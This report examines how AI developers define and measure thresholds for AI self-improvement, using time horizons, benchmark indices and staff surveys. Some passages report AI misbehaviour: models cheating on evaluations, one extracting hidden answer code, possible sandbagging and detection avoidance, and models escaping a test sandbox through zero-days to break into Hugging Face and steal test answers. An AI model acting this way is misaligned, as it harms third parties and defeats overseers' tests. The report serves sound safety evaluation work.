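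The April version also added a lower threshold for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when the company cannot rule out that, without further safeguards, the model could significantly undermine human control by understanding its circumstances and evading basic oversight. This threshold is also level-based and concerns sabotage. Like Anthropic's separate row on misaligned systems, it covers a danger that could arise well before AI changes the pace of research.

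### Other developers

Amazon and Microsoft have used level-based thresholds. Amazon's is AI that can replace human researchers. Microsoft's framework of February 2025 tracks "advanced autonomy", the ability to complete expert-level tasks without human help, and includes AI research among those tasks. Meta's first framework, from the same month, set thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, but not for AI research. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, organised its framework of August 2025 around malicious use and loss of control, and also had no threshold for AI research. Companies revise these documents often, so the 2025 versions may not match their current positions.

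| Developer and threshold | What crosses it | Kind | Baseline | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | every researcher gains the equivalent of a mid-career engineering assistant | level | the same researchers in 2024 | none |
| OpenAI, Critical (leading) | a superhuman research agent | level | none | none |
| OpenAI, Critical (lagging) | a generational improvement in a fifth of the time, for several months | rate | progress in 2024 | 5 |
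| Google DeepMind, acceleration | use of AI substantially speeds up AI progress | rate | "historical rates" | not stated |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI does the work of any Google team improving AI, at similar cost | level | none | none |
| Amazon | AI replaces researchers and fully automates dangerous development | level | none | none |
| Microsoft (2025) | AI completes expert tasks alone, including AI research | level | none | none |

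Smaller developers may have good reason to prefer level-based thresholds. A company that releases a model every year or two has few data points for estimating its rate of progress, and much of that progress may come from methods that others have published. It can still test whether its newest model can do a researcher's work.

### The dispute over fivefold

OpenAI's fivefold rate is the most precise of these and has drawn the most detailed criticism. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the Critical threshold comes too late, that OpenAI alone decides whether its models have crossed it, and that nobody can measure it.

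The strongest objection is about measurement. OpenAI does not define a "generational improvement", say how to decide when two improvements are equivalent, or specify how long "several months" is. Its own example, speeding up the step from o1 to o3 to four weeks, implies that the original step took 20 weeks, but the length of that step depends on which dates are used. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on September 12, 2024, and the full model on December 5. It announced o3 on December 20 and released it on April 16, 2025.

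| From | To | Time taken | A fifth of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 preview | o3 announcement | 14 weeks | about 3 weeks |
| o1 full release | o3 release | 19 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| o1 preview | o3 release | 31 weeks | about 6 weeks |

OpenAI's figure fits the second row, but the framework doesn't specify that way of counting. The fastest version of the test is twice as demanding as the slowest, even with the same two models and the same multiple. Release dates are also a poor measure of progress, because a company can delay a finished model for commercial reasons or give a small improvement a new version number.

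The critic objects equally to the leading indicator. OpenAI offers no benchmark or method for recognising a superhuman research scientist, so the level is no easier to check than the rate. This is in tension with OpenAI's own criterion that it tracks a category only if it can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for severe harm. Yet OpenAI separated self-improvement from its older category of model autonomy because of the risk of a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration".

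Part of the critic's case about measurement goes too far. The post cites an Epoch AI estimate for algorithms used in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The critic concludes that a fivefold acceleration "might already be inside our measurement uncertainty". But the ends of that interval differ by a factor of about 3.2, and a fivefold change is larger. Treat the interval as a doubling time with a middle value of about eight months, and suppose that a later estimate has the same proportional uncertainty:

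| Pace | Middle estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 months | 4.5 to 14.3 months |
| Twice as fast | 4 months | 2.3 to 7.2 months |
| Five times as fast | 1.6 months | 0.9 to 2.9 months |

The interval for a doubled pace overlaps the baseline, while the interval for a fivefold pace is clearly separate from it. Estimates from only a few months of data would be noisier, so even a fivefold change might be hard to confirm quickly. Still, this uncertainty is a bigger problem for Anthropic's twofold threshold than for OpenAI's fivefold one.

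The critic also compares the two multiples and argues that a fivefold rate would let roughly three years' worth of progress pass before OpenAI had to act. Nobody in the comments defended the higher multiple. One commenter wanted to stop AI development immediately. Someone replied agreeing that this would be ideal, but thought a future red line would be more politically acceptable.

There is a reasonable case for the higher multiple, because the two thresholds serve different purposes. METR calls Anthropic's twofold rate an early warning, whereas OpenAI's fivefold rate triggers a halt in development, which would be very costly to a company if the alarm were false. It makes sense to demand stronger evidence for the more drastic step. An ordinary technical advance is also less likely to reach a higher multiple. The jump that came with reasoning models, for example, could meet a twofold test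 but not a fivefold one. OpenAI's requirement that the model *cause* the improvement also guards against this kind of false alarm, but only if the company can identify the cause.

This defence of a high multiple works only if something else gives early warning. In OpenAI's framework, that warning comes from the High threshold, which measures help to researchers and requires little beyond better security. OpenAI could keep the fivefold rate as its condition for halting and add a twofold or threefold rate with less drastic consequences.

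The gap between the companies' thresholds may also be wider than five to two, because their baselines differ. On METR's time-horizon scale, models released in 2024 and 2025 improved at twice the older pace. Five times the newer pace is a doubling every three weeks, or ten times the older pace. If OpenAI used the older trend as its "2024" pace, its threshold would be a doubling every six weeks. A company can therefore double or halve the pace that meets its threshold by choosing a different baseline, even if the multiple stays the same.

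The critic proposes replacing the rate with a level. OpenAI would halt when a model's 50% time horizon, as METR measures it, passed two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference would accept. The critic hoped this would leave about two years to prepare if time horizons doubled every three and a half months. That looks optimistic, because time horizons count working hours, and two months of full-time work is about 330 hours. At that doubling time, a 16-hour horizon would reach 330 hours in about 15 months. The two-year estimate fits better if the two months include nights and weekends.

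A numerical threshold would at least let outsiders see when a model was close to it, and the post proposes that an independent body should decide when a model has crossed it. The critic found that in the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator. In the September card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI again included outside assessments of biological and cyber capabilities, but for self-improvement it reported only the results of its own five evaluations.

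## How is a capability level measured, and where does that fail?

Level thresholds describe situations that companies can't safely or cheaply stage, such as a model helping a real terrorist or doing a research department's work for a year. Testers therefore break the threat into smaller tasks, draw out the best performance they can get from the model, and compare the result with a cut-off. Somebody then has to argue from that comparison either that the model has crossed the threshold or that it is clearly below it. The second finding is called a rule-out.

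### From a threat to a verdict

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures capability in software work. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a computer can check whether the model has succeeded. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and measures each task's difficulty by the average time of those who succeed.

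This makes the tests fair and easy to score, but less demanding than a real job. A researcher at an AI company spends much of the day on problems that nobody has specified, relying on knowledge of the company's code and recent failed experiments. METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks. They also do substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole instead of using an automatic check.

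The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to do as well as it can. METR connects the model to a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and manages its steps, and adjusts the set-up using a few practice tasks. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set. Reviewers check whether the set-up constrained the model too much and whether the model cheated. The process takes at least one or two weeks. Faulty elicitation usually makes a model look weaker than it is, because a broken tool can make a good attempt fail but is much less likely to make a bad one succeed.

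The cut-off score is often a matter of judgement. Anthropic has an internal test suite in which a model attempts scaled-down versions of projects by the company's researchers. The suite's designer judged that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher.

Like Anthropic's 2024 check on software tasks, such a test can show only that a model is below the threshold, because a model that passes may still be unable to do the whole job. If a model passes, the company needs a harder test or other evidence, unless it is willing to act as if the model had crossed the threshold.

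### Saturated tests of research ability

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates them. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge on which all the leading models since 2024 have scored between 88% and 93%. Differences that small could be random noise. Saturation is a particular problem for level thresholds because the company can no longer use the test to rule out that its model has reached the threshold, even if the model is still far below it.

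Anthropic's tests of AI research reached this point with Claude Opus 4.6. Its February 2026 Risk Report stated that the model was at or near the ceiling on most tasks in one internal suite, which involved improving machine-learning code and training small models. In the suite with the 0.6 cut-off, the model scored 0.613. A third test could still measure improvement, since the model solved on average about 21 of its 45 hard problems, which came from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of software engineering problems.

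A margin of 0.013 is weak evidence. If the designer had set the threshold at 0.65, the same score would have been a rule-out. Anthropic did not conclude that Opus 4.6 matched an entry-level researcher. It thought the model might be approaching parity on "well-scoped tasks with clear success criteria", but was still far from automating all of the company's research. That reading is plausible, since the suites consisted largely of well-scoped tasks. But Anthropic then needed evidence about the rest of a researcher's job, which it took mainly from a survey of its own staff.

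### A survey of sixteen people

Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. It included people in infrastructure and maintenance roles because its earlier surveys had focused on heavy users. Some respondents had not used the final version of the model.

According to the Risk Report, none of the 16 thought the model met this standard. They reported that it could not handle a week of ambiguous work alone and knew too little about the organisation to set priorities. They estimated that it raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, which is a researcher uplift of 2. The median estimate would therefore already cross the threshold under the productivity reading of version 3.0, which Anthropic rejected in April.

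METR reviewed this part of the Risk Report in May, with access to the survey questions. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identifies several flaws, and the worst is probably in the answer options. The lowest probability staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, the result would have been a unanimous "unlikely". Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low, and an answer that could mean either 40% or 1% offers little support for that. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

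Anthropic also miscounted the answers. Five of the 16 people had at first chosen an option above the lowest. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a negative answer. The correct result was that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them only after the follow-up, and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in a revised report.

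Following up with just those five could only push the result in one direction, because nobody asked the other 11 whether they had been too sceptical. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone.

The wording may have had a similar effect, because an employee could easily tell which answer the company expected. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and its first line described it as a main input for ruling ASL-4 in or out. (ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's name for its tiers of safeguards.) The crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

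METR considered the sample size a minor issue, and rough arithmetic supports that. If the 16 were a random sample of the staff and all of them had answered no, up to about 17% of the whole staff could still have disagreed, at 95% confidence. If the five initial answers are counted as disagreement, the share is 31%, with an interval from 11% to 59%. A larger survey would narrow these ranges, but it would still only measure what employees believe. METR doubts that those beliefs are well calibrated, based on its randomised trials of AI's effect on software developers' productivity.

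Anthropic's survey asked about replacing researchers, so even a perfect survey would not have covered the danger from faster progress. METR gives the example of AI that does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results while people choose the direction of the research. Progress could then speed up enormously without full automation. Anthropic also examined the pace of improvement and thought it had been fairly steady over the past year or so, but it had low confidence in that estimate.

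METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in the original Risk Report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. This is a weak position for a safety framework, because evidence from public use arrives only after release, too late to help a company decide whether to release a model or start using it internally.

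An experiment could replace some of the opinion. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to work with either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, a later Anthropic model. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. A test like this is harder to saturate than a pass-or-fail task, because a script can often be made a little faster. But the pilot used only one task, and it compared two models with each other, so it doesn't estimate the uplift over working without AI.

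### Time horizons near the ceiling

A time horizon puts a model's level on a scale of human working time, which makes it tempting to use in a threshold. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures. If t is the time a task takes a person, the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the chance is one half. For an 80% chance, the task must be no longer than

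h × (1/4)^(1/β).

With a horizon of 12 hours and an illustrative β of 0.6, that comes to about 1.2 hours, so a model may be dependable only on tasks much shorter than its horizon.

METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). If time horizons double every three and a half months, the two ends of that interval are about a year of progress apart.

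The interval is so wide because fitting the curve requires failures as well as successes, and the suite had few tasks hard enough to produce failures. METR (2026) had enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 took people eight hours or more. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. No task was longer than 30 hours, so the top of the interval is an extrapolation to more than twice the length of the longest task. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, describes even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

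In March, METR (2026) tested how much the estimates depended on its own choices. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and when METR changed all the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, which seems backwards. This happened because removing the failures made the fitted curve steeper, so it dropped to 50% success at a shorter task length.

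*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines the data on human performance. METR's standard method ignores people who attempted a task and failed, which can make a hard task look shorter than it is.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|
| treat all tasks under 15 minutes as solved | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 to 9 hours | METR |
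| use only tasks that are not public | Opus 4.6 falls from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes | METR |
| cap human task times at 8 hours | recent models fall by 10–15% | METR |
| correct for noise in human task times | leading models fall by perhaps 30% (0–60% is possible) | METR |
| take account of people's failed attempts | horizons rise by 28–47% | ErnestScribbler |

Some corrections would raise the 12-hour figure and others would lower it, so no simple adjustment gives the true value. ErnestScribbler also calculated that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical spread between people, would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend over time was much more robust than the individual horizons.

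Equal multiples on this scale also represent unequal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking about two minutes. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

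By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current suite. OpenAI's critic proposed a level of about 330 working hours, roughly 20 times that limit, as a condition for halting.

Cheating made the next measurement worse. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

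| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

The longest of these times, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three estimates robust, but it still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The benchmark scores are relevant evidence. The trend is weaker evidence, because relying on it assumes that the new model has not jumped ahead of it, and capability tests are meant partly to detect such jumps.

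### What the newest tests can separate

In November, METR raised the limit on the task lengths it could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results for public models on a new set of tests, in which some of the added tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models including GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about one working week, or roughly 40 hours, well past the old 16-hour limit.

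METR also added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results are good evidence that models can't yet replace a whole research staff, which has to decide what is worth testing. The design task is less helpful for comparing models, because a test that every model fails can't rank them, just as a test that every model passes can't.

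Grading real work by hand can provide a finer scale. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports how six models did on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points below Anthropic's Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch AI's capability index. A company relying on the index would have missed this difference. However, skilled people have to read and grade all the work.

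Testers can tell that one model is stronger than another, but they are less sure how far either is from a threshold. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this judgement mainly on one test, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic. METR was "uncertain" whether the model could fully automate AI research, but thought it unlikely. In June it had stated flatly that it did not believe GPT-5.6 Sol would enable such automation.

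### Models that hold back

A measured level can also be too low if the model underperforms on purpose, for instance to avoid restrictions that a high score would bring. To do this, it would need some idea that it was being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test might also behave better than it would in ordinary use, so testers could underestimate its harmful tendencies as well as its capabilities.

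Testers look for signs of this in the reasoning that models write out as they work. In 2025, an AI system reviewed GPT-5's reasoning for METR. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review helped establish that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and uncovered many cases of cheating. The method works only while a model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and warned that if later models misbehaved much less, the reason might be that they had learned to avoid detection.

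### When a company cannot rule a danger out

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter tier of safeguards, because of the risk that it could help someone make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. The company had not established that the model had crossed the capability threshold for these safeguards, but applied them because it could no longer rule this out.

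According to Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, these safeguards by then included automatic filters that check the model's use in real time, vetting of users who are exempt from the filters, and controls against theft of the model's weights. Claude Sonnet 4, which was noticeably weaker in biology and chemistry, remained under the less extensive ASL-2 protections. Precaution makes sense here because unnecessary filters are expensive and annoy some legitimate scientists, while missing filters could contribute to a pandemic.

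Anthropic was less cautious about AI research in February 2026. When its automated tests could no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 was equivalent to an entry-level researcher, the company ruled it out anyway, using the staff survey. It did publish a separate report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage, which concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR (2026) agreed, though again partly because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

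OpenAI faced the same kind of decision about cyberattacks that summer, after an incident outside any planned evaluation of the threshold. In July it disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had broken out of a test environment and reached the internet using a zero-day, a previously unknown software flaw. The models then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

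Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, reported that several experts thought OpenAI's models had reached its Critical threshold. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said the unreleased model appeared to meet the criteria. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the criteria supported this, since the models had spent a weekend trying different attacks and combining several zero-days. OpenAI did not answer directly when asked whether the models had met the threshold, but it promised a technical report after a review.

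A model meets the threshold if it passes either of two tests. The first is whether it can find and exploit zero-days "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The second is whether it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets, given only a broad goal. Johnson conceded that the first test was open to dispute because it was unclear whether the flaws in this case were severe enough. One break-in also can't show that a model could do the same to "many" systems. The second test fits the incident better, but people could still disagree about whether the strategy was new or whether Hugging Face was well defended. A real attack is strong evidence that a model has an ability, but this one didn't settle whether the model met the threshold.

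On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a forthcoming model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company reached this conclusion the previous night, after a few days of internal tests and assessments by experts. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing. It also planned to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model. Much like Anthropic in 2025, OpenAI acted without waiting for proof that a model had crossed a threshold.

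The announcement did not resolve the July dispute. OpenAI noted that it had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High and that Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but it gave no separate rating for the unreleased model that had taken part.

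## How is the rate of AI progress measured?

A company can test a single model to see whether it has reached a capability level, but to measure a rate of progress it needs scores for several generations of models on the same scale. Individual benchmarks saturate too quickly for this, often within months, so researchers have to combine many of them.

### One scale from many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

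score = σ(a × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope, meaning how sharply scores rise as models improve. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it 88%.

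A computer estimates C, D and a together by searching for the values that best match all 1,324 recorded scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit can compare two models that never took the same test if other models' scores link the two tests. It doesn't use release dates or training computation, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

The units are arbitrary, since adding 10 to every C and D would leave all the predictions unchanged, as would doubling them all while halving every slope. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers present AI capabilities, the public index fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This doesn't make GPT-5 15% more capable, just as a day at 23°C isn't 15% hotter than a day at 20°C. But the 20-point gap between them can be used to judge the size of other differences on the index. Epoch AI finds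 that the best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models.

### Anthropic's index and the slope ratio

Anthropic adopted the method in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. Its version, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models have results on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores. Outsiders can apply the method to public data but can't reproduce Anthropic's scores.

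To look for acceleration, Anthropic plots its models' scores against time and fits two straight lines, one to the earlier models and one to the later ones. It then calculates

slope ratio = late slope / early slope.

If the early slope is the baseline rate, this ratio is the multiple in a rate threshold. Anthropic includes only models that set a new record among its own models, each at its best setting, so the lines are based on few points.

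For Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried three places to put the break between the earlier and later trend lines, and the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at the next model, Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. Moving the break to Opus 4.6 more than doubled the later slope because only Mythos Preview came after it, so that one model largely determined the slope. Anthropic could have reported a ratio above or below 2 from the same data.

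Anthropic checked the result by removing whole families of benchmarks and groups of models, and found the ratio relatively stable. It also refitted the index for each earlier release date, using only the data available at the time. This second check is useful because a break in the trend means little if every new model looks like a break when it is released.

The index is still least precise for the newest models, whose scores determine whether the slope has changed. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, leaving few that could help estimate its score precisely. Ho and colleagues also think their fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks, because hardly any model does well on them.

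### A straight line on one scale, a curve on another

A slope ratio also depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose a model's capability rises by exactly one unit a year, and its time horizon quadruples with each unit (the numbers are invented, but the scores follow from the formula above with a slope of 1):

| Year | Capability above the benchmark's difficulty | Score on the benchmark | Time horizon |
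|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1 hour |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 4 hours |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 16 hours |
| 3 | 3 | 95% | 64 hours |

The three columns describe the same models, whose capability rises steadily. Progress appears to be slowing when measured by benchmark score, which gains 23 points, then 15, then 7, but accelerating sharply when measured by time horizon, which gains 3 hours, then 12, then 48.

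In general, if one scale y is a function f of another scale x, then y′ = f′(x) × x′, and so

slope ratio in y = slope ratio in x × f′(late) / f′(early).

When the conversion is linear, as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, f′ is constant and cancels out, so mistakes in anchoring an index don't affect the ratio. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd relays a report that Anthropic had set the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130. Such a mistake would change every AECI score but not the slope ratio. A nonlinear conversion can change the ratio, and nobody knows whether the conversion from benchmark results to real capability is linear.

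Test scores are good at ranking models. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A model that solves half of them is probably better at mathematics than one that solves a third, but the scores don't establish how much better. A ranking is often enough to apply a level threshold, but applying a rate threshold requires knowing how large the gaps between models are.

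Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale measures the size of the capability gaps between models. In the ECI, the gaps come from the choice of an S-shaped curve and the assumption that the same curve, stretched and shifted, fits every benchmark. Without that assumption, the data can rank models but can't determine the distances between them. Time horizons have real units, but taking them literally leads to strange results. METR estimated time horizons of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, this step was larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it was about 1.3 doublings.

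Lewis is right that the scale is partly a matter of convention, but a threshold can be useful even if its scale is conventional. Anthropic illustrates its doubling with effective compute, and the ECI has a fairly direct connection to that. In three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models each, Ho and colleagues found that capability rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training computation:

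C = k × log(computation) + constant,

where the constant is higher for better algorithms. If this holds, doubling the slope of the index doubles the growth of effective compute on a logarithmic scale, whatever the value of k.

The baseline is much less certain. In the study's units, the best models improved by 0.55 a year. With the average k of 0.168, that implies effective compute grew about 26-fold a year, which is between Anthropic's ninefold illustration and its 35-fold baseline of 2024. But k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three families, so the growth could be anywhere from about 16-fold to 98-fold a year. The slope ratio avoids this problem because k cancels out. Still, twelve models from one company, much weaker than today's best, are thin evidence that the relationship is linear.

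### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The speed-up around 2024 is the best test so far of whether these methods can detect a real acceleration. Ho and colleagues used a computer to locate the break in their data, which came out as April 2024. The slope was 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it. The ratio of about 1.95 fell just short of the detection limit of 2 that they had set.

Epoch AI took a different approach in its study of April 2026. It used four measures:

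- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics tests
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks

It fitted eight candidate shapes to each. Three were a single straight line, a line with one possible break, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five curved upwards at different rates, and the most extreme, a hyperbola, reached infinity at a finite date.

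A flexible curve will nearly always fit past data better than a straight line, so Epoch AI compared how well each predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the early part of the data, measured its errors on later AI models, added one more observation and repeated the process. The main criterion was the error over the following six months. Epoch AI also removed single observations or short blocks of data to check whether a different curve would then perform best.

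On the three measures that showed acceleration, the separate straight lines for reasoning and other models predicted best overall. They allowed for a one-off jump as well as the steeper slope. But several of the upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the study could not determine a growth rate. Progress may have moved to a faster but constant pace, as the straight lines imply, or it may still be accelerating, as the curves imply. Anthropic's threshold now requires that further acceleration seem likely, and these fits don't show whether it is.

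WeirdML V2 was the exception, because a single straight line fit its data best. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained their models for the benchmark's conditions, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools. WeirdML V2 also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to rule out a break in the trend. The measures that did accelerate are mostly in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers, which makes these subjects the easiest for companies to train on.

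Lewis suggests instead that new benchmarks may have exaggerated the progress of reasoning models. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of these models. They also separate models more sharply, with slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as those of older tests. Adding them may have tilted the index towards those skills.

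METR's time horizons could have a similar flaw. The easiest quarter or so of the tasks are mostly very short software actions, and the rest are mostly longer projects. The trend steepens roughly when models have solved the short ones. If time horizons do have this flaw, they and the ECI are not independent evidence of acceleration. Lewis calls the evidence for the flaw far from conclusive, and it doesn't explain the whole speed-up. But it does make the 2024 data better evidence of acceleration in mathematics and programming than in AI generally.

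The time-horizon trend also depends on which years are included. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* derives its doubling time of three and a half months from two different estimates:

| Models included | Doubling time | Multiple of the old seven-month pace |
|---|---|---|
| released in 2024 and 2025 | 4 months | 1.75 |
| midpoint used in the post | 3.5 months | 2 |
| released in 2025 only | 3 months | 2.3 |

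The first and last rows fall on different sides of a twofold threshold. The result also depends on the success rate used. A commenter on the post noticed that time horizons at 80% success seemed to have returned to their earlier slope after OpenAI's o3, though at a higher level. Todd similarly found that Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50% success, but on or slightly below it at 80%.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the models after it

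Mythos Preview was the first model to stand clearly above Anthropic's AECI trend. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 and found a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview sat about 5.8 points above the line. Dividing one by the other gives

5.8 / 13.6 ≈ 0.43 years,

so the model was roughly five months ahead of schedule.

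That figure is imprecise. In June, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview's highest score as 158.91, with a 95% interval from 156.19 to 162.84. Applying the same margins to the 5.8-point lead gives a range of about 3 to 10 points, or roughly three to nine months. This range doesn't include uncertainty about the line itself.

A five-month lead could come from a faster pace or from a single jump. If Anthropic's pace had permanently increased, later models should have risen further and further above the old trend line, whereas after a one-off improvement they should have stayed a constant distance above it. Mythos Preview is a single data point, so it fits both explanations equally well.

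Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, was only about 1 point above the old line. This is weak evidence against an acceleration, because Opus 4.7 was a less capable model and came out too soon for Mythos Preview to have contributed much to its development. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, concluded that Mythos Preview owed its lead to its greater size. Judging by its price, Todd thought Mythos Preview might be about five times larger than its predecessor. If so, Anthropic had two families of models on two different lines, and the slope ratio mixed them by following whichever model held the record. Opus 4.7 did not hold the record, so it left the ratio unchanged, although it was one of the most informative data points available.

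Claude Mythos 5, released in June, was a better test because it set a record. It scored 161.29, which is 2.4 points above Mythos Preview. The expected gain over the roughly nine weeks between the two releases, at 13.6 points a year, is also about 2.4 points. Anthropic concluded that progress was continuing along the old trend, "simply shifted up" by the earlier jump.

This was the most natural reading, but nine weeks is too short to be confident of it. If the pace had doubled, the expected gain would have been about 4.7 points instead of 2.4. The difference between the two is smaller than the margin of error on either model's score. Some of that error probably affects both models in the same way and cancels out, but the published intervals can't be used to work out how much. The result counts against the steepest of the April estimates, 67.4 points a year, which would have meant a gain of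 nearly 12 points. It isn't precise enough to distinguish an unchanged pace from a doubled one. METR later estimated, based partly on internal data, that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

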